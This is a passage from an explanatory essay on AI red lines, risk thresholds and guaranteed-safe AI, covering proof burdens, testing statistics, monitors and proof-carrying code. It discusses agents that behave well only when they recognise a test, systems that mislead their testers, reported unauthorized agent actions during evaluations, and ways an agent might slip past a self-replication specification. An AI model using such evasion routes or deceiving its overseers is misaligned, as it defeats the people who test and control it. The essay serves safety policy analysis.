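- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines.

Replication, weapons and cyberattacks are on both lists. The Forum article leaves out power seeking and deception but adds everyday harms, such as defamation, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

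A ban on power seeking would be very hard to write into law. The OECD article uses it as its example of a red line that is difficult to define, because a system might gather computing power or faster access to information for a benign purpose. The article suggests defining power seeking as something like taking an action that substantially increases the system's capability to achieve goals in future. That is clearer than "unduly", but installing useful software might qualify, so the rule would probably need a list of exceptions.

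The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception also concern what a system is *able* to do, whereas the Forum article concerns what it does. A model that could copy itself but never did would breach the Beijing line but not the Forum's. A ban on an ability is easier to enforce, since one successful demonstration in a laboratory proves a breach. But developers might have to remove a useful skill to comply, because a model skilled enough to manage a company's servers can probably also copy itself onto them.

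### From proof to shutdown

The Forum article, the OECD article and Russell's statements describe roughly the same procedure for enforcing a behavioral red line:

1. Policymakers and experts define the line precisely enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it.
2. Before release, the developer shows that its system will not cross it.
3. After release, software watches for violations automatically.
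4. If it detects one, the system shuts down, and the provider withdraws it from the market and may have to pay a fine.

The argument depends mostly on the developer's duty to show compliance before release. In February 2026 Russell told Amitabh Sinha, in *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, that because nobody understands how current systems work, the only thing anyone could prove is that they are not safe. One violation proves that a system breaks the rule, but passing a thousand tests does not prove that it never will. So when nobody knows whether a system complies, the developer may release it if regulators have to show that it is dangerous, but must wait if the burden of proof is on the developer.

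Supporters defend the second arrangement by comparing AI with nuclear power. According to the OECD article, a prospective operator must prove an extraordinarily low probability of failure, even if it does not yet know how to design a plant that reliable. As in Russell's story of the bird breeders, the standard is not lowered because developers find it hard to meet. How low the probability should be for AI and whether any developer of language models could meet such a standard are separate questions.

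Proposals also differ on what evidence would count. In his December 2023 statement, Russell asks for proofs. The Forum article calls formal proof the "gold standard" for software but allows other approaches, including safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting). The Beijing statement accepts "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

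The Beijing version's weak point is that it includes empirical evaluations. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI assurance, argues that behavioral tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) cannot establish that a system has no hidden objectives, however well they are done. The Beijing line on deception requires establishing almost exactly that. A system able to mislead its testers could pass their tests, so passing would be poor evidence that it isn't deceptive.

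Detection and shutdown are the backup in case the evidence turns out to be wrong. Russell suggested in July 2024 that the law might require a detector that users cannot remove, with an off switch. In his December 2023 statement, he applied the idea to open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it. In the same statement, he described removing the safety training from open-source models as trivially easy. Anyone who can do that might also remove the termination code, unless the hardware blocked the altered copy from running.

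A shutdown can also come too late. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that ending a process does not undo harm it has already done in other systems. This matters especially for self-replication, because switching off the original leaves its copies running. The paper describes a monitor that would act earlier, checking the system's current state, the action the system is about to take and the applicable rules, then allowing the action, holding it or stopping the system. Such a monitor can help only if every consequential action has to pass through it.

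As in his Senate testimony, Russell also hopes that red lines would have the side effect of making developers learn to predict and control their systems. He and his co-authors therefore want compliance to be hard, requiring measures "well beyond simple output filters". This is an unusual aim for a safety rule, but a line that a company could fully meet with an hour's work would do little to improve safety engineering, even if it prevented real harm.

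### Are red lines good rules?

Critics say the lines are too vague to enforce. One commenter on a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about a call for international red lines asked where the draft agreement was and took its absence as a sign that nobody could write one. The standard reply is that definitions improve with use. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) proposes using incident records to identify, refine and enforce red lines.

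Some of that evidence now exists. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Records like these could help regulators decide where testing ends and breaking in begins. They would help less with weapons advice, where the difficulty is what the user already knows, and hardly at all with differences between countries' defamation laws.

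Another complaint is that red lines don't prevent most harms. A commenter under Marcus's post thought Russell's ban on self-replication might be workable but expected such rules to cover only a small part of the total risk. Russell agrees that red lines are insufficient, and he relies on their side effect, that companies learn how their models work in order to comply, to reduce the remaining risk. Whether companies learn this depends on how they comply. A company that keeps its model on an isolated machine can prevent self-replication without learning anything about how the model works. But isolation would ruin an agent sold with internet access and the ability to run programs, so the side effect is more plausible for such agents.

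*PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) takes the complaint further. It argues that banning specific outputs means trying to list every dangerous topic, wording and context, which is an endless task, and adding entries only after something has gone wrong. It proposes drawing red lines around the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs instead. The criticism is fair for content policies that prohibit, say, instructions for making a particular drug, but less so for a ban on breaking into computers, which covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. A ban on weapons advice falls in between, since it is general but a developer may end up enforcing it topic by topic.

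That leads to the worry that companies will add an output filter and claim compliance. Suppose a filter misses only one in 10,000 harmful requests in a test. An attacker would search for wording that gets through, rather than choosing requests at random, and could then reuse and share it. The OECD article therefore asks developers to show that a system behaves properly for essentially all inputs, including those designed to trick it. A regulator who enforced that standard would reject the filter, but one who accepted an average error rate would let it through. The objection still applies to any law that doesn't specify the standard of evidence.

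Finally, red lines may prohibit legitimate uses. Another reader of Marcus's post proposed that no AI agent should act in a critical situation without human supervision, and someone asked how that would apply to a self-driving taxi, which makes serious decisions almost constantly. The lines in the Forum article are narrower, and several contain exceptions for authorized conduct. A security firm could still use AI to break into a client's network with the client's consent, and an army might be able to use it in combat.

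The exceptions make the rules more reasonable but harder to enforce. Software can often detect that a program has copied itself or entered another computer, but detecting a violation also requires checking who was entitled to give permission and whether they gave it. An attacker who forged that permission could get a system to cross the line while its logs recorded the action as authorized.

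## How much safety is being asked for, in numbers?

Nobody can be certain that an AI system will never cross a red line, so someone has to decide how much doubt to accept. In guaranteed safe AI, the answer is a number. A quantitative safety guarantee is a justified upper bound on the probability that a system violates a stated requirement. For instance, a developer might show that an AI agent has less than a one in a million chance of copying itself without permission during a year of normal use. Such a bound needs a definition of failure and a period, or number of uses, over which to count. It also depends on assumptions about the world, and even a proof that covers every possible input holds only if those assumptions are true.

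Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "societal risk curve", which sets how many accidents of each size society will tolerate per year, presumably fewer for worse accidents. They think the public should ideally settle such criteria by collective deliberation. NDTV reported from New Delhi in February 2026 that Russell likewise wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. According to an unofficial summary of one of his question-and-answer sessions, published on the site Stellar Moments, society might tolerate an AI system impersonating a human once a month, but a risk of human extinction of only about one in 100 million per year. Impersonation is one of the candidate red lines in the World Economic Forum article, so if the summary is accurate, Russell does not take "never" literally for all of them.

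### Airliners, reactors and bridges

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept a fault that could destroy an airliner only if it is "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage, and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material.

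Engineers can't run a reactor for 10,000 years to see whether it complies, so they estimate how often individual pumps, valves and operators fail, then work out which combinations of small failures would cause a large one. They usually draw these combinations as a diagram called a fault tree. They can do this calculation only because they understand how the plant works. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example of how much such understanding can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

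### "Off by a factor of 10 to 50 million"

Russell compared AI with nuclear power at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Mint (2026), he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year. He added that some AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 percent, and that engineers at those companies had told him 60 or 70 percent. He concluded that "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million."

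The printed figures don't give that result. Ten percent is one million times larger than one in 10 million, and 70 percent is seven million times larger. With a standard of one in 100 million, the factor would be 10 million to 70 million. That is close to what he said, so he probably had the stricter standard in mind.

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) also quotes Russell asking companies for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to "one in a hundred million, in line with nuclear reactor requirements". He made a slightly different argument in an interview the same month, reported in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025). He argued that if people accept a one in 10 million chance of a meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be one in 100 million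 to one in a billion. A column by Tanit Koch in The New World gives yet another nuclear figure.

| Report of Russell's view | Tolerated nuclear accident, per year | Tolerated extinction or loss of control, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Whitworth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |
| Cumming | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Mint | 1 in 10 million | – |
| Koch | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |

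Russell's standard for extinction is fairly stable, but his nuclear figure varies by a factor of 100. Even the loosest version is 100 times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage. He may be thinking of a worse kind of accident, or of design targets for newer plants. His calculations of how far AI falls short of his standard also vary. He told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous", but the estimates of 10 to 25 percent quoted in the same article would make them at least 10 million times too dangerous by his standard.

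A bigger problem is that the nuclear standard is a rate per year, whereas most of the extinction estimates have no period attached. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates the two kinds of figure because some risks recur every year and others come from a single event, such as the invention of a new technology. Comparing them requires converting one into the other. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate, which covered ten years. Ten percent spread evenly over ten years is about 1 percent a year, or roughly a million times Russell's standard. Alternatively, Russell's standard of one in 100 million per year adds up to one in 2 million over 50 years, and estimates of 10 to 70 percent are 200,000 to 1.4 million times higher than that. A fair comparison therefore makes the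 gap 10 to 50 times smaller than Russell suggested, though still very large.

His standard is also less extreme than it sounds. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) points out that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year means about 80 expected deaths per year, counting only people alive today.

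### What testing can establish

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent, since a system with a higher failure rate would very probably have failed at least once. For large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a bound of one in 1,000. A bound of one in 10 million requires 30 million failure-free trials, and one in 100 million requires 300 million.

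Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. But by the 3/*n* rule, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of completing the test without one.

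A developer can run thirty million trials on a chatbot automatically, but that would only bound the failure rate per prompt. If a service answers a billion prompts a day, one failure in 10 million prompts means 100 failures a day. To keep the chance of any failure in a whole year below one in 10 million, the service could fail on no more than about one prompt in four billion billion. Testing that directly would take about 30 million years at a billion prompts a day.

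The trials also have to be representative of real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the million safe miles would then be weak evidence of safety. Some users also try to make chatbots fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

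### Combining smaller guarantees

Engineers can show that a failure is very unlikely with far fewer trials if they know how a system's parts fit together. Suppose two monitors check an AI system's outputs, and each misses one dangerous output in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same output only once in a million. Confirming that rate directly would take three million dangerous outputs without a joint miss, whereas 3,000 without a miss would support the figure for each monitor, with slightly less overall confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing this with different sensors on a car, or with several models that look for malicious inputs.

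This calculation assumes that the two monitors' misses are independent. If the second monitor misses one in ten of the outputs that the first one misses, the joint miss rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than it would be with independent misses. If the two always miss the same outputs, the second adds nothing. Two language models trained on much the same text could easily have the same blind spots, and an attacker would look for inputs that exploit them.

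Testing whether the two monitors' errors are independent would take about as many trials as testing the pair directly. To show that the second monitor misses at most one in 1,000 of the outputs that the first one misses, a developer would need about 3,000 such outputs. Since the first monitor misses only one in 1,000, finding them would take about three million trials. The developer therefore needs another reason to believe that the errors are independent, for example that one monitor reads the system's text and the other uses hardware to block network connections.

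A developer can also prove that a system is safe according to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The main risk is then that the world model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and the system provably meets its requirement for *n* steps in the model, then it meets the requirement in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

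Small errors add up over many steps. With *ε* at one in a million and 100,000 steps, the bound is about 0.90, which allows a failure probability of almost 10 percent. The real risk may be much lower, because an error in the model need not lead to harm. But to guarantee a risk of one in 10 million over those 100,000 steps, *ε* would have to be about one in a trillion. Nobody could establish that by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, since it would take about three trillion correct predictions. The confidence would have to come from well-tested science, or from a model conservative enough to cover its own errors.

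### Agents that may recognize a test

The testing calculations assume that a system behaves in tests as it would in use. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) argues that for some AI systems this assumption fails so badly that no safe and valid test exists. Bengio and Russell are among its authors, and it came out a month before the paper on guaranteed safe AI.

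The paper is about long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to make plans and prefer the one they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024 that a sufficiently advanced agent that maximizes reward has a reason to eliminate anything that might interrupt its reward, including people who could switch it off. Omohundro described much the same danger.

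A tester who wants to know whether an agent would escape human control could give it a real opportunity, but then it might succeed. The tester could offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that realizes this is a test has a reason to behave well, because it will only be deployed if it passes. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use, or misbehave only when its supervisors aren't looking. The 3/*n* rule doesn't help here, because a million good results from an agent that knows it is being tested show only how it behaves in tests.

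Cohen expects tricking agents to work for a while. He said researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that the technique works on the most advanced agents, but none of those results would apply to the first agent able to see through the trick.

The paper therefore recommends a ban. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024) quotes the central demand: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). Governments would also control the resources needed to build them. On the podcast, Cohen suggested identifying such agents by their dangerous capabilities and the computation used to train them, and exempting systems that purely imitate people. He would relax the rules once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

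Some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", as Cohen himself pointed out. But nobody knows how to tell them from the dangerous ones or build them reliably, so a ban would block some good systems too. The dilemma also applies only to tests of behavior. If researchers could reliably read an agent's plans from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to give it a chance to escape. The exemption for imitators would also cover fewer systems than it might seem. Cohen described the chatbots of the time as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text, but developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning to train models for reasoning and long tasks.

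### Estimates that nobody has measured

Engineers calculate a reactor's risk from records of how its parts fail. The extinction estimates of 10 to 70 percent are personal judgments, and Russell heard the highest ones in private conversations. Sarah Erfani, a University of Melbourne professor on the same panel in New Delhi, told Mint she didn't expect "doom and gloom" in the next five years.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability, and that almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile once extinction is a possible outcome. It takes the Manhattan Project as its model. In 1942, scientists worried that an atomic explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether such a reaction could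 release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it could not. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, argues that a risk analyst would multiply the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is, but that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard in the first place.

In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell replies in part by rejecting the idea that insiders exaggerate the danger to raise their companies' value. He said that more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning of enormous risk, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was warning about extinction before OpenAI existed. This is decent evidence that the insiders are sincere, but their estimates of the risk are still guesses.

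His comment in Cumming's article that the companies "can neither justify nor improve those numbers" is a better reply. If developers have to show that the risk is below one in 100 million, it doesn't matter much whether 10 percent is accurate. A company that dismisses it as guesswork still has to justify a lower figure. Tegmark draws the same lesson from the Manhattan Project. In News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he says it's "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and calls on companies to calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligent AI, a probability he calls the "Compton constant".

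A threshold also partly answers the worry that preventing extinction justifies any sacrifice, because a developer who meets it can go ahead. But someone must still decide which systems are dangerous enough for the rule to apply, since requiring such a calculation for a spam filter would make no sense. Bethe and his colleagues also had well-tested physics, and no comparable theory exists for large neural networks.

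## How is guaranteed-safe AI supposed to produce a guarantee?

Bethe and his colleagues could rule out a runaway reaction in the atmosphere because they had equations for how air gains and loses energy, a clear statement of what must not happen, and a calculation that connected the two. The paper on guaranteed safe AI proposes to assemble the same three things for AI systems, and calls them the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. Since nobody has equations for what a large neural network will do, the world model describes how the network's actions affect the world.

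Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, a computer scientist at Oxford, led the drafting. The other core authors were Russell, Bengio, Tegmark, Seshia, Omohundro and Christian Szegedy, and nine more people contributed. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design back to a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

### The definition

A guaranteed safe AI system, by their definition, is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. It must meet three conditions:

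1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk.
2. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may do so with a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance.
3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

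The third condition is lopsided because a model that leaves out something that could happen may lead a regulator to approve a dangerous system, whereas allowing for things that could never happen may lead the regulator to reject a safe one.

An appendix gives the formal version:

- A policy *π* takes everything the AI system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action.
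- A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification *ψ* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model.
- A verifier *V*_ψ computes or estimates that number, and may return a set of possible values.

A guaranteed safe AI system is a combination ⟨*π*, *m*, *ψ*, *V*_ψ⟩ for which *V*_ψ(*π*, *m*) lies in some permissible set.

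The world model returns a set of distributions because its designers may not know the right probabilities. Suppose the designers of a delivery robot know only that a driver will hit it in one to three of every 10,000 road crossings (this example is not from the paper). If *ψ* is the probability of a safe crossing, the verifier returns the range 0.9997 to 0.9999. A regulator who requires at least 0.9995 can approve the robot, but one who requires at least 0.9998 has to reject it, even though the true probability may be high enough.

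The verifier may also keep improving its estimate as it runs. A footnote requires each set of possible values to contain the earlier ones, which would make the estimate less precise over time. The intended requirement is probably the reverse, that each set be contained in the earlier ones.

The definition allows the policy to be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that the network, or each output before it takes effect, satisfies the specification. Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI system limited its channels to the outside world, whereas guaranteed-safe AI requires the verifier to approve whatever gets out.

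One could instead work out how the network makes its decisions and prove something about that process directly. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could succeed but may often be harder, because describing an environment can be much simpler than describing how to act well in it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can explain how to play well that briefly.

### Three ladders

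The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Equal numbers in different columns of the table don't mean equal rigor.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator, learned from data | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
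| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, compared with human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system | Standardized tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few tractable properties | Randomized tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proven faithful to the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
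| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, plus a bound on what remains uncovered at any time |
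| 9 | – | – | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proof that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues set a minimum level only for verifiers, which must reach level 8, 9 or 10 to give strong guarantees. They classify named approaches to world models and specifications one by one. The verifier cutoff is in some tension with the definition, which accepts an "asymptotic guarantee". A level 6 verifier offers such a guarantee, since it would eventually try every input. But if a developer stops it after a month, it gives no figure for how much it has missed, whereas a level 8 verifier does.

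**World models.** Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings. For more complicated settings, the paper expects AI systems to write most of the model. A single learned model tends to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, so one proposal, from Bengio, is to train a neural network to sample many theories in proportion to how well they explain the data. People could also check the theories if they were written in a readable form. This approach would reach level 2, or level 4 if the model passed further checks.

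At level 4, someone proves that the simplified model allows everything the laws of physics allow the real system to do. Even that would not settle every safety question. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

People are the hardest thing to model, since an accurate model of human behavior would itself be a general-purpose AI system. The paper avoids this problem by listing the things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the verifier to check them all. Designers can also combine models of different rigor, such as a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a looser one of the pedestrians around it.

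**Specifications.** Levels 1 and 2 roughly correspond to RLHF and constitutional AI, respectively. A behavioral red line belongs at level 3 because it is a limited property that someone writes out by hand. At level 4, a robot's specification might say in formal logic that its arm must not move while touching a person, with a neural network used to recognize what counts as a person. The proof then depends on how accurately the network recognizes people. Level 7 would amount to writing down everything people want, which Russell assumed in his older work that nobody could do.

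The levels in between would require a definition of harm. An appendix proposes one that gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and sets a default utility that is normal for the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one. Suppose a navigation app sends a driver down a flooded road, an outcome with a utility of 0.3, when the default is 0.8 and another route would have given 0.8. The app has harmed her. If it merely fails to mention a scenic route with a utility of 0.9, it hasn't harmed her, because she still gets the default. Most of the difficulty now lies in choosing the default, and the authors call the definition only a starting point.

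A safety specification can express properties that reward functions typically can't, such as the order of events or what would have happened otherwise. But it must not contain a quantity that can grow without limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world. The paper gives this rule so that a specification can be satisfied completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure". A machine that maximizes paperclips always has a use for more metal and power, whereas one whose specification requires at least 100 paperclips can stop once there are 100.

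A limit alone does not quite achieve this. Suppose the machine maximizes the *probability* that it has made 100 paperclips. That probability can't exceed 1, but the machine could keep recounting and guarding the paperclips forever to raise it from 0.999 to 0.9999. The specification also needs a threshold at which the result is good enough, which the permissible set in the formal definition provides. Even then, the specification must be worded accurately, because a capable system may find ways to satisfy it that its writers would hate.

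**Verifiers.** Below level 8, the verifier is essentially an increasingly thorough tester. From level 9 upwards, its result also covers untested cases. The authors consider level 9 enough where there is a formal proof, because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, which may be a few hundred lines long. A rival company or government can also check the proof without trusting whoever wrote it. The authors hope this would help countries reach agreements on AI, just as being able to verify each other's nuclear activities has helped with arms treaties.

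Finding the proofs takes highly specialized labor, even for simple properties of ordinary software. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to do most of it, and describe a training loop based on Szegedy's work. One model translates mathematical statements from the existing literature into a formal language, and another tries to prove them. If a translated statement is provable and useful in the same places as the original, the first model learns from it as a correct translation, while the second learns from its successful proofs. The proving system would only add facts to a library, so Dalrymple and colleagues think it could become expert without becoming dangerous.

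Engineers also have to divide large systems into pieces. Seshia's approach is to prove something about each component and combine the results into a proof about the whole. Nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car's vision component to recognize a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define a collision. They can therefore write the specification for the whole car and work out what each component has to contribute. The paper's sketch for such a car also includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions, such as those about the weather, still hold, and a simpler backup system with fewer safety requirements.

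### A red line as a specification

The paper doesn't work through a proof for a red line, but a hypothetical example shows how its three components could turn "no self-replication" into something provable. A company uses an AI agent to maintain software on four of its servers. The agent's weights, the numbers its neural network learned in training, fill a 500-gigabyte file on one of the servers.

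The specification is that for the next 30 days, no computer outside a list *H* stores or runs the agent's weights, and no more than five copies run at once on the computers in *H*. *H* contains the four servers, and only two named employees can change the list. This allows the routine copying that maintenance may require. Formally, *ψ* is the probability, according to the world model, that the specification remains true at every step.

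The world model covers the operating system and the network. A state records which files each server stores, which programs are running and with what rights, and which connections are open. The agent's actions are system calls, the requests by which a program asks the operating system to read a file, start another program or send data. The model specifies what each call does. It represents the rest of the internet only as a source of messages, any of which may arrive at any time.

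The proof is by induction. At the start, one copy of the weights exists, on a computer in *H*. The verifier then goes through every kind of call and shows that if the specification holds before the call, it holds afterwards:

- A call to read the weights fails, because the operating system gives that right only to a separate loading program.
- A call to start a new copy goes to the loading program, which refuses if five copies are running or if the target computer is not in *H*.
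- A call to send data succeeds, but the agent can't send a file that it can't read.

It follows that no sequence of calls, however long, can violate the specification. The proof does not involve the neural network or any prediction of which calls it will choose, because it covers every call the network could choose.

Under the model, then, *ψ* equals 1. If the designers add to the model a chance of at most one in 100 million per month that a hardware fault disables the file permissions, the guarantee becomes a probability of at least 0.99999999. They could also cap the data that leaves the servers at 10 megabytes a day. An agent that obtained the weights could then send out only 300 megabytes of them in 30 days, or 0.06 percent, and would need about 137 years to send the whole file.

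All of this depends on an operating system that behaves as modeled. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites the seL4 microkernel, a small operating system core, as an example of a system built with formal proofs of its properties, though this took "gargantuan effort".

The world model leaves out a good deal. The agent could persuade an employee to carry the file out on a disk. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The specification also defines a copy narrowly. The agent might send out instructions for training a similar model, and no part of that message would match the weights file. And if the weights stay with the company that sells the model, the agent on the customer's server may be only a small program with an access key. The program could then be copied out many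 times a day without exceeding a 10-megabyte cap, so the specification would have to restrict the use of keys instead.

Finally, an attacker who stole an administrator's password could add his own computer to *H*, and the proof would still be valid for the altered list.

The time limit helps with some of these problems. The paper suggests requiring a system to pass verification again at the end of a fixed period, or else shut down or switch to a safe mode. A shorter period makes the proof easier and gives the designers a chance to correct the model, but it can't bring back a copy that has already escaped.

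### Well-founded AI and formal oracles

The self-replication proof restricts a network from the outside, without anyone understanding how the network works. Russell would prefer systems whose inner workings people understand, which is the aim of well-founded AI. In his July 2024 talk, he said engineers could analyze such systems as they would an airplane or a nuclear power plant. His main candidate for the components is probabilistic programming. According to AI2050, his fellowship project starts from the hypothesis that an AI system can't be general-purpose unless it has knowledge and can draw conclusions from it.

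Suppose a program for a home security system states that a burglary happens on one night in 1,000, that the alarm rings on 95 percent of nights with a burglary, and that it rings on 1 percent of nights without one. When the alarm rings, a general inference procedure calculates that the probability of a burglary is about 9 percent. The owner can read each statement, check it against records and change it without affecting the others. If she buys a sensor with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, she changes one number and the probability rises to about 49 percent. A neural network trained on the same records might give equally good answers, but she could not look up the sensor's false alarm rate in the network or correct it in one place.

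Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend probabilistic programs, but only for writing world models. The agent can still be a neural network, whereas Russell's version applies the idea to the agent itself.

In a formal oracle, the AI component only chooses the next step in a proof or calculation, from what may be thousands of mathematically valid options. A separate program carries out that step and lets the AI do nothing else. A poor choice wastes time, but even a malicious one can't lead to a false conclusion. This makes the component's competence and motives much less important, and is why Russell expects such systems to be reasonably easy to prove safe. The theorem-proving system that Dalrymple and colleagues want to train is very close to a formal oracle. Formal oracles, which are Russell's third option for a world that had to shut other AI down, could therefore also supply the verifier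 for the rest of the programme.

He said that oracles can tell people only the true consequences of the information they receive, and therefore can't lie or manipulate. But those consequences are guaranteed to be true only if the information is. An oracle given the wrong strength for a type of steel may prove that a dangerous bridge will stand. The claim about manipulation is also a little too strong, since a system that chooses among many true statements could choose misleading ones. It would have much less room to mislead if it could only answer yes or no to a question someone else has asked. A true answer can also help a person who wants to do harm, so an oracle needs rules about which questions it may work on.

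### Software that carries its own proof

The hardware that Russell proposed in his Senate testimony, as a defense against people who run unsafe systems on purpose, relies on proof-carrying code. The computer scientist George Necula published this technique in 1997. It works as follows:

1. The owner of a computer, or a regulator, states the rules that every program must obey.
2. Whoever writes a program also supplies a formal proof that the program obeys them.
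3. Before running the program, the computer checks the proof against the program's actual code.
4. If the proof fails, the program doesn't run.

The guarantee doesn't depend on who wrote the program or whether anyone altered it before it reached the computer. If an alteration makes the program break the rules, there can be no valid proof that the program follows them.

This works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a proof checker for the mathematical language Metamath that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length. If a proof takes 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search may have to try about a trillion combinations. Splitting the proof into two independent halves of 20 choices each reduces that to about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro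 therefore expected AI systems that break proofs into smaller goals to become good at finding them. By 2022, a system from Meta could prove 82.6 percent of the theorems in Metamath's library.

Computers today run any software that they don't recognize as malicious. Russell would replace them with computers that run only software that comes with evidence that it is safe. At first the evidence could be as simple as a digital signature from an authorized producer, which web browsers already check. But a signature shows only who made the program, and a licensing authority has to decide which producers are authorized. A proof makes that authority unnecessary, though somebody still has to write the rules that the proof must satisfy.

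He chose hardware because he thinks it is essentially impossible to police the spread of software, whereas only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. To speed up the change, software companies could release new versions that run only on the checking computers, so anyone who wanted current software would have to switch.

Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to all kinds of machines. They call a system "provably compliant" if it provably meets a formal specification. In provably compliant hardware, secure electronics check each action against a "provable contract" before the device takes it. Without proof of safety, a DNA synthesizer would not make a sequence and a drone would not take off. "Meta-contracts" would govern how people may change the contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure.

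For AI itself, Tegmark and Omohundro propose three steps. AI systems discover useful knowledge and algorithms, other AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code, and a global standard ensures that powerful hardware runs only such code. They consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, so the programs people finally use would generally not be neural networks. They argue that this need not reduce performance much. Neural networks are good at learning because engineers can improve them through many small adjustments, but once a network has found a good algorithm, conventional software could run it just as efficiently.

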